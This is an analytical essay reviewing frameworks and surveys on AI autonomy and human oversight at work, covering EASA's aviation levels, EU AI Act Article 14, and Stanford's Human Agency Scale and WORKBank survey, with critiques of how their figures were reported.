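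In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues that humans must remain the sole decision-makers and warns against any framework that could grant AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. Level 1 meets that condition, but Level 2B does not, because the user has only partial authority. The agency says that the user at Level 2 keeps full oversight and remains accountable. This seems an incomplete answer to the pilots, who could end up accountable for decisions they were only supervising. The agency acknowledges that it will have to reconsider who is accountable at Level 3.

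The proposal also sets limits that apply at every level. Halldale quotes the agency as saying that it will initially restrict how critical an AI system can be, and that safety-related systems may not keep learning while in service. Developers would have to train a new version offline and introduce it through a controlled change process.

### Oversight without levels

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires providers of high-risk AI systems (the companies that develop them or put their name on them) to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for signs that something is wrong, and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system safely. The design must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency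 to rely too much on a machine's output.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes the amount of human oversight depend on the risks, the context and the system's "level of autonomy", but the Act has no scale for measuring autonomy. A provider could use a scale from elsewhere or describe what the system does on its own. Either way, the provider would have to show that the oversight works.

Most of these powers resemble a veto or a chance to correct the result afterwards. The article generally gives no one the right to approve an action before the system takes it. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows some exemptions for policing and border control.

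High-risk systems include those used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An AI tool that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, so a recruiter must be able to reject its ranking. The refund agent probably would not be high-risk, in which case Article 14 would give the shop's supervisor no rights.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the recruitment tool, from 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, 2026). They will apply to AI embedded in products that EU safety law already covers from 2 August 2028 (Leaseurope, *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*, 2026).

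Article 108 of the AI Act requires the EU to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, instead of applying Article 14's human oversight duty to aircraft directly. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to those requirements. A manufacturer seeking approval for a virtual co-pilot would therefore meet the oversight duty through aviation rules, whose dates depend on EASA's progress.

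Level 3B is the hardest to reconcile with Article 14 because it has no end user to override the system. mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) describes a solution proposed in the June draft, "delegated oversight", in which an independent system emulates a watchful human. Such a system might catch faults faster than a person could. But Article 14 calls for oversight by natural persons, so a second machine would at best meet the article's purpose, not its wording.

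### A label, a certification duty and an oversight duty

J3016 is a recommended practice, so it is not enforceable by itself, and its levels describe systems without setting a safety standard for them. A carmaker that advertised a Level 2 system as Level 3 might break consumer law, but SAE could not take the car off the road. Reavis says the levels created a basis for controls that get stricter as autonomy rises. The levels make such controls easier to write, but a legislature, regulator or insurer still has to write them and decide what each level requires.

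The label still matters because it indicates whether the driver has to watch the road. A driver who mistakes Level 2 for Level 3 may be reading when they need to take over, and the car may give no warning.

In aviation, the level affects whether a product gets approved. An applicant has to classify its system and justify the classification, and the amount of evidence EASA expects depends on the level and the seriousness of a failure. EASA's concept papers are not binding, but the agency can attach special conditions, which are extra requirements for a product with features that existing rules do not cover. EASA's AI roadmap says the agency was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects this way. A manufacturer that cannot meet a special condition does not get its certificate, so the levels can have legal effect in individual projects before the general rules are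 finished.

Article 14 will make a person's ability to intervene enforceable, whatever autonomy level the provider assigns to the system. If a recruiter could not override a system's ranking of job applicants, its provider could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 26 also requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so the recruiter would need permission to use the override.

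## The Stanford Human Agency Scale and its survey of 1,500 workers

The Human Agency Scale rates a task by how much a person needs to contribute when an AI agent helps with it, whereas SAE's levels describe a car and EASA's describe an AI system used in aviation. Shao, Zope and colleagues, all at Stanford University, proposed the scale in *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) and used it to survey 1,500 American workers about tasks in their own jobs. The team included computer scientists and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. They also asked 52 AI specialists what the AI systems of early 2025 could do, and combined the two sets of answers in a database called WORKBank.

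### Five levels of human involvement

| Level | What the AI agent can do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H1 | Handles the task entirely on its own | Transcribing data to worksheets |
| H2 | Needs minimal human input to perform at its best | Accepting payments on accounts |
| H3 | Works in an equal partnership with a person, and the two do better together than either would alone | Planning transport systems |
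| H4 | Needs human input to complete the task successfully | Dispatching electric power |
| H5 | Cannot function without continuous human involvement | Editing a publication |

The examples at H1 and H2 appear in *Human Agency Scale Framework*, a set of online notes on the paper. The other three come from occupations whose workers chose the corresponding level for more of their tasks than any other level.

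At H2 and H3 a person improves the result, but at H4 and H5 the agent fails without one. For example, drafting replies to customers is at H2 if a supervisor's quick read improves an occasional sentence, but at H4 if the agent often can't finish a reply until the supervisor explains what the warehouse agreed to. Rating a task H3 also means predicting that the person and the agent will do better together than either would alone, and only experiments can show whether they do.

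Shao and colleagues describe the SAE levels as "AI-first". They wanted a scale that starts from the person so that it would cover both automation and augmentation, where AI helps someone work better. They recommend automation for tasks at H1 and H2 and augmentation for those from H3 to H5. A developer who knows a task is at H1 can build an agent to run unattended, whereas an agent for an H3 task has to communicate and coordinate with its human partner.

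Shao and colleagues say that different levels suit different kinds of AI. A higher number means more human involvement, but they reject the idea that H5 therefore respects workers most. For example, if copying figures into a worksheet were an H5 task, the worker would have to do tedious work with a poor tool.

The scale also leaves out who has the authority to decide. A supervisor who releases each refund with one click gives very little input but holds an approval right over every payment, while a clerk who feeds receipts to an agent all day is continuously involved but may have no authority. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workplaces that already use AI, notes that this kind of research mostly examines what workers want AI to do, and not the authority and accountability they have to work under once an employer has installed it.

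### How the researchers built WORKBank

Shao and colleagues started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which lists 18,796 tasks in 923 occupations. They had an AI model, GPT-4o, judge which occupations mainly involve computers and which tasks a person could finish on one. They also dropped tasks that people do once a month or less. This left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations.

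Between January and May 2025, the researchers recruited 1,060 people through Prolific, a platform for research participants, 184 through the freelance marketplace Upwork, and 434 through LinkedIn and flyers. These add up to 1,678, although the paper's main text gives 1,676. The recruits gave 7,016 task ratings. The researchers then dropped every occupation with fewer than ten participants, leaving 1,500 workers, 104 occupations and 844 tasks.

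The survey began with a short spoken interview. Workers described their job, usual tasks and tools, talked through the three tasks that took most of their time, and said how they imagined using AI. The researchers expected speaking to be quicker and more natural than typing, and they wanted workers to think about their real working day before giving any numbers.

Workers then rated individual tasks, skipping any they had never done. For each task they first said how worried they would be about losing their job if an AI could do it, and how much they enjoyed it, leaving pay aside. Next came the question about automation desire. Workers had to suppose that an AI could do the task completely, and answer "how much do you want an AI to do it for you?" The options were:

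- 1, not at all
- 2, slightly
- 3, moderately
- 4, a lot
- 5, entirely

Workers first rated how much the task involved physical action, uncertainty or high stakes, specialist knowledge, and dealing with people. For the agency question, they then imagined that AI was assisting with the task and answered "how much of your collaboration would be needed to complete this task effectively?" The options were no collaboration (H1), limited (H2), moderate (H3), considerable (H4) and essential (H5).

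The preliminary questions probably made workers answer more thoughtfully, but they may also have influenced the answers. A worker who has just said she enjoys a task may feel inconsistent if she then says she wants an AI to do it.

The 52 specialists were 25 doctoral students, 15 people in industry, six postdoctoral researchers and six professors. The team found them by word of mouth, and 14 were doctoral students or postdocs at Stanford. At least two specialists rated each task on the same two scales, this time judging how completely AI could do it and how much human involvement it would require.

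The specialists agreed only moderately. Their ratings had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.539 for capability and 0.511 for human involvement, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Krippendorff suggested a minimum of 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. The team arranged extra reviews to keep the standard deviation of the ratings for each task at 1 or below, but two specialists could still differ by a whole level.

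### What workers wanted to hand over

Workers rated their desire for automation above 3 on average for 389 of the 844 tasks (46.1%). Shao and colleagues call an average above 3 a positive attitude. Strong feelings were rare, with 60 tasks averaging 4 or more and 52 averaging 2 or less.

The cut-off of 3 makes workers look more reluctant to hand over tasks than they were, because 3 means "moderately" on this scale and isn't a neutral midpoint. Workers would still quite like to hand over a task that averages 2.8, so they didn't necessarily want to keep the 53.9% of tasks that missed the cut-off. Only 52 tasks averaged "slightly" or less.

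Tax preparers gave scheduling client appointments 5.00 out of 5, the highest score. Keeping files on emergency calls (4.67) and correcting errors in pay (4.60) came next. Most of the top-scoring tasks are record-keeping, but computer research scientists gave 4.17 to approving and adjusting budgets, so some workers are happy to hand over an approval.

The lowest-rated tasks are harder to characterise. Editors predictably did not want AI to write articles (1.60), but ticket agents were just as unwilling to give up tracing lost baggage (1.50). Librarians wanted to keep cataloguing books (1.67), a task outsiders might consider a chore.

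In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above 3. One art director hoped AI would make the workflow less tedious but ruled out "content creation". Another would use it to summarise tasks or tighten up writing, but never to replace an artist or to brainstorm. These workers objected to AI in the part of the job they regarded as theirs, but most would accept it in some other part.

When workers rated a task 3 or higher, the researchers asked why and let them choose several reasons. The most common reason was freeing up time for higher-value work, which appeared in 69.4% of these responses. Repetitiveness and better quality each appeared in 46.6%, and stress in 25.5%. Workers who rated a task 1 or 2 did not see the list, so these figures do not describe the workforce as a whole.

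Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed or feared losing their jobs over. Both relationships are weak, so knowing that a worker enjoys a task is not enough to predict reliably whether they would mind an AI doing it. The correlation with automation desire was −0.28 for enjoyment and −0.22 for worry about job loss, where −1 would mean that the rankings were exactly opposite and 0 that they were unrelated.

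### Desire set against capability

Shao and colleagues then sorted the tasks into four zones by how much workers wanted them automated and how capable the specialists thought AI was of doing them. The counts below come from the percentages in the paper's appendix.

| Zone | Workers' desire | AI capability | Share of tasks | Number of tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automation "green light" | High | High | 43.13% | 364 |
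| Automation "red light" | Low | High | 31.64% | 267 |
| R&D opportunity | High | Low | 12.68% | 107 |
| Low priority | Low | Low | 12.56% | 106 |

Workers' desire to automate a task was only weakly correlated with AI's ability to do it (0.17). So a company that automates whatever the technology can handle will often pick tasks that its staff would rather keep. Specialists rated AI as already capable of 631 of these tasks, and workers were less keen to give up 267 of those.

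The zones put 471 tasks on the high-desire side, but only 389 tasks averaged above 3, most likely because the zones also count tasks averaging exactly 3 as wanted. If so, nearly a tenth of all the tasks would change sides if ties were treated differently, and "red light" is a strong label for some of the tasks just below the line.

The researchers also used the zones to examine investment. They had an AI model match each of 1,723 AI companies backed by Y Combinator, a prominent start-up investor, to the tasks its product was meant for. Of these matches, 41.0% fell in the red-light and low-priority zones, which the researchers described as a critical mismatch.

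But those two zones contain 44.2% of the tasks, so start-ups choosing tasks at random would have produced a similar result. The paper reports no significant difference between the zones in the average number of companies per task. The evidence suggests that start-ups disregard workers' wishes, not that they work against them.

A comparison with actual AI use has a similar weakness. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of the use of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, in December 2024 and January 2025. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign of unmet demand, but part of the explanation may be that far more Americans write software than work as municipal clerks or online merchants.

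### Where workers and specialists disagreed

For the agency question, the researchers used majority votes to give each task one level from the workers and one from the specialists. The two levels matched for 26.9% of tasks (227). Workers chose more human involvement than the specialists for 47.5% (401), which leaves 25.6% (216) for which they chose less.

When workers and specialists disagreed, workers wanted more human involvement about two-thirds of the time. For 16.4% of all tasks, workers' ratings were two levels higher than the specialists', according to Stanford SALT Lab's project website, *Future of Work with AI Agents*.

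The gap was often widest in routine office work. The specialists put most of the tasks of medical transcriptionists, travel agents and bookkeeping clerks at H1, while the workers favoured H2. Financial examiners, who check that banks comply with the law, chose H4, while the specialists chose H1. In other occupations the workers chose the lower level. Aerospace engineers mostly chose H3 for work that the specialists mostly placed at H5. Public relations staff and transport planners also asked for less involvement than the specialists thought necessary.

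Shao and colleagues expect friction as AI improves, because employers will be able to remove workers from tasks that those workers want a part in. This could well happen, but the ratings do not show whether workers or AI researchers are right about a task. A transcriptionist has probably seen more misheard drug names than an AI researcher, who probably has a better idea of what next year's software will be able to do.

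The team linked the tasks to broad skills, then ranked the skills by average wage and by how much human involvement the specialists thought the tasks needed. Organising and prioritising work ranked 11th by wage but first for human involvement, while training and teaching ranked 21st and second. Shao and colleagues see this as an early sign that interpersonal and organisational skills will become more valuable and information-processing skills less valuable.

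These rankings are not enough evidence for the forecast. The ranking for organising work is based on six tasks, and the ranking for teaching on four. The researchers expect "updating and using relevant knowledge" to matter less, but it ranks second by wage and still ranks fourth for human involvement. Both rankings describe a single moment, so neither can show that demand for a skill is rising or falling.

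### Forty-seven occupations, not 45% of workers

The survey's best-known figure, 45.2%, is the share of occupations (47 of 104) in which H3, an equal partnership with AI, was the dominant level that workers chose. *H3 as the Dominant Worker-Desired Level*, another set of online notes, lists the shares for all five levels, and each converts to a whole number of occupations.

| Dominant level among workers | Share of occupations | Number of occupations |
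| --- | --- | --- |
| H1 | 1.9% | 2 |
| H2 | 35.6% | 37 |
| H3 | 45.2% | 47 |
| H4 | 16.3% | 17 |
| H5 | 1.0% | 1 |

Editors are the only occupation at H5. Specialists rated 16 occupations mostly at H1, including computer programmers and proofreaders, while workers rated only two that way.

Stanford helped to spread the misreading. *What Workers Really Want from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), states that most respondents favoured collaboration, with 45.2% wanting an equal partnership and 35.6% wanting human oversight at critical points. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) correctly describes these figures as shares of occupations, but misprints 45.2% as 43.2%.

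An occupation can count as H3 (equal partnership) even when few of its workers' answers were H3. WORKBank has about eight tasks per occupation. Suppose an occupation has three tasks at H3, two at H2, two at H4 and one at H5, which makes H3 dominant. If seven workers rated each task, H3 won each of its three tasks with three votes, and nobody chose H3 for the other five, then only nine of the 56 ratings were H3. This case is extreme, but it shows why nobody can convert the count of 47 occupations into a share of workers. Stanford SALT Lab published the data in July 2025, so anyone can calculate the share of individual ratings directly.

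The 46.1% figure has been misreported in the same way. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a widely read annual review of AI, reports that 46.1% of workers actively want AI to take over their tasks. The paper claims that the average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of *tasks*.

Stanford HAI's article also reports that 45% of workers doubted the accuracy of AI and 23% feared losing their jobs. Those percentages apply only to the 28.0% of participants who expressed fear or another negative feeling when they talked about using AI. Of everyone interviewed, about 13% expressed doubts about accuracy and 6% a fear of losing their jobs. The true figures may be higher, because the interviewers asked how people imagined using AI, not what worried them.

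### Needed or wanted

Shao and colleagues describe the workers' answers as the level of involvement they desire, but the question asks how much collaboration "would be needed" to do the task effectively. A supervisor might believe that an AI could settle every complaint without her and still want to handle the awkward ones because she enjoys them. She would have to choose H1 to answer the question accurately.

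Researchers who reuse the Stanford data or question disagree about what the ratings measure. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026) calls it "required human agency". *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), which draws on the Stanford data, treats the same ratings as the level of involvement workers want to keep. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) repeats the word "needed" in its own survey but describes the answers as desired levels.

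If workers answered the question as written, the 47.5% figure is much weaker evidence of their preferences. The specialists used the same scale, so the two groups would have disagreed on a factual question, how much help the AI needs. Retraining or a convincing demonstration might then close the gap. If workers instead answered with what they wanted, a better AI would leave the gap unchanged or widen it.

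Workers' answers probably reflect a mixture of what they think the task needs and what they want. Those who chose H3 or above saw a list of possible reasons, most of which concern need, such as specialist knowledge or quality checks. But one reason is that the task involves high-stakes decisions "which I would like to control". Offering this preference as a reason encourages people to treat the question as partly about what they want.

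The question on automation desire asks only whether workers want an AI to do the whole task. It would have recorded the supervisor's wish to keep the awkward complaints, but not how she would like to divide them with an AI. Most people take the Human Agency Scale to measure that second kind of preference. A later survey, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), asks people more directly how they would prefer to divide agency with an AI.

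### What the averages hide

Each participant rated only about four tasks, so a task in an occupation with ten participants could have fewer than ten ratings. Even if filtering had removed none of the 7,016 ratings, the average task would have had about eight, and some had fewer. Ten emergency telecommunicators took part, but their average rating of 4.67 for keeping call files is possible only if three, six or nine of them rated that task.

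So few ratings would be enough if workers in the same job largely agreed, but they did not. In an appendix, Shao and colleagues fit a statistical model that explains each rating by the worker's background and opinions, the task, and a remainder. The background includes age, income, experience and use of AI. The variance due to the task was 0.066, and the variance of the remainder was 1.254. The task's share is therefore

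0.066 ÷ (0.066 + 1.254) = 0.05

or 5%. The remainder is not all disagreement about the task. Some of it comes from people who give high or low scores to everything, because the model has no separate term for each worker.

Averaging over eight people reduces the remaining variance to 1.254 ÷ 8, or about 0.157, which is still more than twice the variance due to the task. By this estimate, most of the difference between two tasks' averages comes from who happened to rate them. The perfect score for scheduling appointments was probably partly due to luck, and another group of tax preparers would be unlikely to repeat it.

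Workers' opinions about AI in general made a large difference to how much they wanted automation. Those who strongly agreed that AI relieves tedious work gave ratings about 0.7 points higher than the model's comparison group, after allowing for the other factors. A typical task differed from the average by only about a quarter of a point. Workers with over ten years' experience were somewhat more in favour of automation than those with one or two years, so long experience alone does not explain reluctance.

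Shao and colleagues regard the 5% as a real signal, and checked their results on the 238 tasks where it was clearest, meaning those on which workers agreed relatively well and whose averages were far from the overall mean. In this group, the task's share of the variance rose to 40.5%, and each of the four zones held almost the same share of tasks as before. The green-light zone, for example, held 41.6% instead of 43.1%.

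The rise to 40.5% is not very informative, because choosing tasks with high agreement and extreme averages raises that share almost automatically. The stable zones are more reassuring because they suggest that the overall proportions would change little with better data, though not that any particular task is in the right zone. WORKBank is therefore a reasonable guide to how mixed workers' wishes are, but a poor basis for automating a particular payroll office's work without asking the people who work there.

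Majority votes lose detail in a similar way. Two tasks can both be rated H3, one because everyone chose it and the other because votes were scattered from H1 to H5 with slightly more at H3. A standard partnership might suit the people doing the first task, but it would give many of those doing the second a larger or smaller role than they asked for.

### Missing jobs and ageing ratings

Shao and colleagues define an AI agent as software that cannot take physical actions, so WORKBank excludes most of what nurses, electricians and warehouse staff do. It also leaves out 183 of the 287 computer-using occupations for lack of participants. Its 844 tasks are about 4.5% of those in O*NET, so 46.1% of them is far less than 46.1% of American work. The researchers also note that O*NET does not yet list the new tasks that AI may create.

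Everyone took the survey online, and well over half the participants came from Prolific. People who take online surveys are probably more comfortable with software than their colleagues are. Shao and colleagues respond that their sample resembles the US workforce in its spread across sectors and covers a wide range of people, although it leans young. That spread helps with the balance between sectors such as finance and education, but it doesn't show that bookkeepers on Prolific have the same views as bookkeepers who don't use it.

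The researchers also acknowledge that some workers may have hidden their views because they feared for their jobs or suspected surveillance. Others may have misjudged what AI can do. Partly to compensate for this, the researchers required at least ten participants per occupation and included the specialists' ratings, although neither measure can uncover views that workers withheld.

The specialists' ratings are also becoming outdated. The paper reproduces interviews with three mathematicians. One called AI "useless at this moment", another saw no use for it in mathematics, and the third, who worked on computer-checked proofs, wanted much more of it. The specialists rated most of mathematicians' work H5. These judgments are about the AI of early 2025 and are not a reliable guide to what AI can do now.

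*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) offers some later evidence by testing AI agents on 130 tasks built from the duties workers most wanted to delegate. The tasks come from 35 WORKBank occupations that had high total wages and whose workers, on average, wanted automation. In one task, an agent does a reporter's fact-checking by comparing several years of water-quality data with official guidance. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code scored 45.9% on the harder half of the test, the highest of 36 combinations of model and software. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in the month the Stanford survey closed, scored 21.9% with the same software.

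An agent's score can double in a year on work that people want to hand over. The same results suggest that the Stanford specialists overestimated AI in some cases, since they had already rated it as capable of three-quarters of the tasks in WORKBank. But the two measures are not directly comparable, because Li and colleagues designed their tasks to be difficult, with cluttered and conflicting files, and an agent gets no credit for a chain of reasoning if it misses a single step.

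Workers' preferences may also have changed, now that many more of them have used an agent. Shao and colleagues call for repeat surveys to track such changes. As of May 2026, Stanford SALT Lab's website listed JobBench and a study comparing how people and AI agents carry out the same work, but no second round of WORKBank.

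## Later studies of how much autonomy workers want AI to have

WORKBank's results could not show whether workers wanted a bigger role in their tasks than the experts thought necessary, or only expected the AI to need more help. Researchers studying worker preferences in 2026 asked more about why people want to keep a task, and some interviewed workers whose employers had already introduced AI.

### Enjoyable tasks and pointless ones

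In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues used the Stanford scale to survey 202 American workers and 197 American developers, all recruited through Prolific. The survey covered 171 tasks in 22 occupations. Each task received ratings from at least three workers who knew it well and at least three developers, who answered as if they were designing an AI system to help with it. The term "developer" is used loosely, since the 197 had to use AI at least once a week and hold a technical, non-managerial job, but did not have to build AI systems for a living.

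Workers and developers both answered the Human Agency Scale, but Ranjit and colleagues do not report how their answers differed. The study therefore does not show whether developers plan a smaller role for workers than workers want. As for the AI's character, workers tended to want a straightforward, tolerant and practical system, while developers leaned towards a polite, strict and imaginative one.

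These gaps are weaker evidence of disagreement than they seem. The two groups' ratings of a task differed by an average of 1.21 points on a five-point scale over whether the AI should be straightforward or polite, but they differed by 0.82 points even on the trait with the least disagreement. With fewer than four worker ratings per task, chance alone would produce a sizeable gap between groups with the same views. The politeness question was also loaded, because it offered politeness "even if that means not being fully honest".

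Most of the study concerns what tasks mean to people. The workers answered 33 questions about each task, such as whether it made them happy and whether they could do it in their own way. Ranjit and colleagues then extended the ratings to 10,131 tasks by having GPT-4o imitate workers. Tasks that resembled patented AI inventions scored higher than others for novelty, happiness and freedom, which explains the worry about joy in the title. The differences are small, between 0.11 and 0.29 points on a five-point scale, and the real workers' ratings did not confirm the largest one, for novelty.

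Patents show what inventors are working on, so this result can't be used to tell whether workers would give up tasks they enjoy. Ghia and colleagues, in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, address this more directly by using the same 202 workers' answers to study tasks that people find meaningless. They combined five ratings, including whether a task felt pointless and whether anything important would change if the worker stopped doing it, into a meaninglessness score based on David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs". For tasks that scored one standard deviation higher, workers' wish for automation was 0.39 points higher on the five-point Stanford question, and the human involvement they thought necessary was 0.22 points lower. The score also varied between tasks within a single job. One nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful but recording vital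 signs less meaningful.

Ghia and colleagues conclude that these tasks are promising to automate because workers want to be rid of them and think the AI can manage them with little help. The second reason is weak, because workers who think a task is pointless may not much mind if the AI gets it wrong.

Processing loan applications and drafting legal documents both scored high for pointlessness. Workers also cared less about whether the AI gave explanations on such tasks. But mistakes in either task can seriously harm customers, so workers' boredom is a poor reason to drop the checks.

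### Handing over the work but keeping the decision

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, by Wheeler and colleagues, tried to separate how much of a task people would give to an AI from which rights they would keep, since the first does not show the second. Between April and July 2026, they surveyed 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents in nine areas of life, including work. Each person rated one randomly chosen use from each area, which produced 2,601 ratings. The ratings measured how much of the task people would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

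| Area of life | Average wish for automation (0 to 4) | Share who wanted the AI to do the entire task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Travel | 2.40 | 21.1% |
| Communication | 2.37 | 25.3% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 17.0% |
| Work | 1.96 | 11.1% |
| Physical health | 1.95 | 10.4% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 10.0% |

Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much automation people wanted. After allowing for other factors, people who trusted the agent one point more on a five-point scale wanted 0.47 points more automation. People also wanted more if they liked the idea of the AI taking the lead, had already used AI for that task or expected to save money. They wanted less if they worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling. Concern about privacy made no measurable difference after allowing for the other factors.

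The amount of human collaboration that people thought a task needed also did not predict their willingness to delegate it to AI. That question closely resembles the Human Agency Scale, so a high level on the scale does not necessarily mean that a worker refuses to delegate. Someone can believe that a task needs a good deal of human input and still want AI to do most of it.

Respondents who wanted any automation also described how the AI should do the task. Of the 2,156 usable answers, 48.0% included a request for the AI to carry out the task itself, 66.2% included a request for help or suggestions, and about a quarter included both. One person wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to ask for approval before confirming them. Requiring approval at that point is sensible because confirming an appointment is the first step that commits anyone's time.

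Wheeler and colleagues call this arrangement "bounded autonomy". They suggest that people distinguish between carrying out a task and having authority over its consequences, and that some also value taking part for its own sake. Respondents also trusted an AI agent working alone less, which is another reason to stay involved. They rated it 3.02 out of 5, compared with 3.41 for a human worker and 3.43 for a human and an AI together.

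Only 8.8% of the usable answers (about 190) explicitly mentioned keeping a right to review, approve, choose, override or make the final decision. The true share may be higher, because the question was about how the AI should do the task, and people may have taken their own final say for granted. The survey shows that some people want bounded autonomy, but it doesn't show that most do. Its respondents were also unusually familiar with AI (88% described themselves as at least moderately knowledgeable), and they were judging imaginary agents.

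Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on approval in *You Shall Not Pass!*, though only for software developers at Microsoft. They adapted a five-level scale by Endsley and Kiris that distinguishes required approval from an optional veto.

| Level | What the AI may do | What the developer keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Nothing | All the work and every decision |
| L2 | Make suggestions | All the work and every decision |
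| L3 | Produce work that takes effect only after sign-off | An approval right |
| L4 | Decide and act by default | A veto right |
| L5 | Decide and act | Little or no involvement |

The 448 developers wrote about where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. Three AI models then assigned each answer the highest level its writer would accept. Two researchers rechecked a sample and agreed closely with the models. Of the 1,535 answers, 74% were rated L3 or below, 10% L4 and 16% L5.

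Developers who gave up the approval right were therefore more likely to give up the veto too than to keep it. The way the answers were sorted may partly explain this. One developer imagined a manager specifying what to test and then "AI handles it", which was counted as L5 even though the developer had not ruled out stopping a test. The researchers also assigned answers that fell between two levels, about 8% of the total, to the lower one, so the 74% may be a few points too high.

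The typical ceiling was L3 for coding, testing and infrastructure, but L2 for design and planning and for a group of tasks that included mentoring and communication. Developers also kept more control over tasks they identified with. One enjoyed coding and so did not want to give an AI a design and have it write all the code.

Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let the AI produce the work, even when they could approve or reject it. But accountability made no clear difference to whether they would accept a veto instead of the right to approve. One developer explained that approving a code review "puts my name on it". Approval gives a person responsibility as well as control, so someone who will have to answer for the result may prefer to do the work themselves.

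Choudhuri and colleagues had a narrow sample. They invited 8,000 developers and got usable answers from 5.6% of them, all at a company that has embraced AI. The factors they measured, including the type of task, explain only about 7% of the variation in the level of autonomy people accepted. Consistent differences between individuals explain roughly another 42%. A team that set one level for everyone would probably give many of its members more or less control than they wanted.

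### Answering for decisions the AI made

*From Tool to Agent*, by Christine Lee and colleagues, describes earlier workshops that Woodruff and colleagues held with 54 knowledge workers from seven industries. The participants often expected generative AI to do menial work while people checked it, and they worried about losing skills and about dehumanisation. Their expectations are weaker evidence of support for human review than a stated preference would be, because people can expect an arrangement without wanting it.

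Lee and colleagues interviewed 16 American workers who had used an AI system in their jobs for at least three months. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance, and five in management or in jobs directed by a scheduling system. Each interview lasted about 90 minutes and included a demonstration of the system. The researchers sorted the systems into three roles.

| Role of the AI | Who decides | What the worker has to answer for | What workers asked for |
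| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant | The worker | Their own decision | Warnings about when the system may be unreliable |
| Arbiter | The AI | The AI's decision, when a customer asks about it | Reasons they can pass on, and a way to add missing facts |
| Manager | The AI, by default | Any departure from its instructions | The criteria it uses, and a way to challenge recurring patterns |

The doctors worked with assistants. A radiologist wanted the software to warn him when a scan was of poor quality or did not resemble its training data. He also thought experts and trainees needed different explanations, because an expert wants a quick check on a judgment already made, while a trainee needs to learn how to make one.

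In the banks, an automated system approved or refused loans, and staff had to tell the customer. One banker said that "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". A loan officer had two customers in very similar situations, one of whom had referred the other. The system approved one and refused the other, and he could do little more than apologise. Two branch managers thought the system had missed the context of bankruptcies that followed medical-insurance problems or natural disasters. They had few ways to add that context or change the result.

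Lee and colleagues call this separation "accountability-authority asymmetry". A better explanation would help the loan officer talk to his customers, but he would still be defending a decision he could not correct. To remove the asymmetry, the bank would have to give him some authority over exceptions or make someone else answer for them.

In the managerial systems, people can keep the right to reject an AI's recommendation but find it harder to use. A recruiting director had the authority to reject the AI's recommendation, but said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". Agreeing took no effort, while disagreeing meant persuading the team, so the director had a strong incentive to agree.

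Besides its size, the study's main weakness is that each role comes from a different kind of work. All the AI assistants were in healthcare and all the AI arbiters were in banking, so some of the differences may be due to the field rather than the AI's role. Some of the systems may also have followed fixed rules, which would make them a limited guide to working with modern agents.

### Preferences after experience

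People who have used AI more tend to accept more autonomy. The Microsoft developers with more experience of AI tools tended to accept higher levels, while years of experience in software engineering made no clear difference. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task, by 0.16 points, other things being equal. In usage logs from Claude Code, experienced users similarly approved fewer individual actions.

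The two surveys don't establish that workers will want less control once they get used to AI, because both questioned people only once, and those who were keen on AI from the start probably used it sooner and more often. Experience can also reduce trust. Wheeler and colleagues cite research in which people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still outperformed humans. Researchers would need to follow the same workers for months, through successes and failures, to find out which effect is stronger.

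Workers sometimes show through their behaviour an objection that a survey would miss. One worker at a multinational chain told Lee and colleagues that when someone visits to check whether staff are following the automated schedule, they comply for a while, then go back to arranging the work as they like. A manager who checked the records after a visit might think they had accepted the system. Lee and colleagues also cite research on warehouse workers who find ways around performance metrics while appearing to comply.

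*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) applies the Stanford levels to 250,000 conversations with AI, according to how much control the person kept. A conversation shows what someone typed, but usually not whether they checked the answer afterwards or rewrote it in another program. Someone who gives a single instruction and leaves may trust the AI completely, or may plan to read the draft later.

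The categories also retain the Stanford scale's mixture of how much the AI needs human input and how much control the human has. The fourth level, for example, is labeled "human leads, AI assists" but defined as the AI requiring human input to succeed.

### Oversight without approval

Many people who want oversight of AI may not want the right to approve each of its actions. Wheeler and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which a majority of American adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. More control could mean approving each action, but it could equally mean being able to switch the AI off, correct its mistakes or refuse to have it at all.

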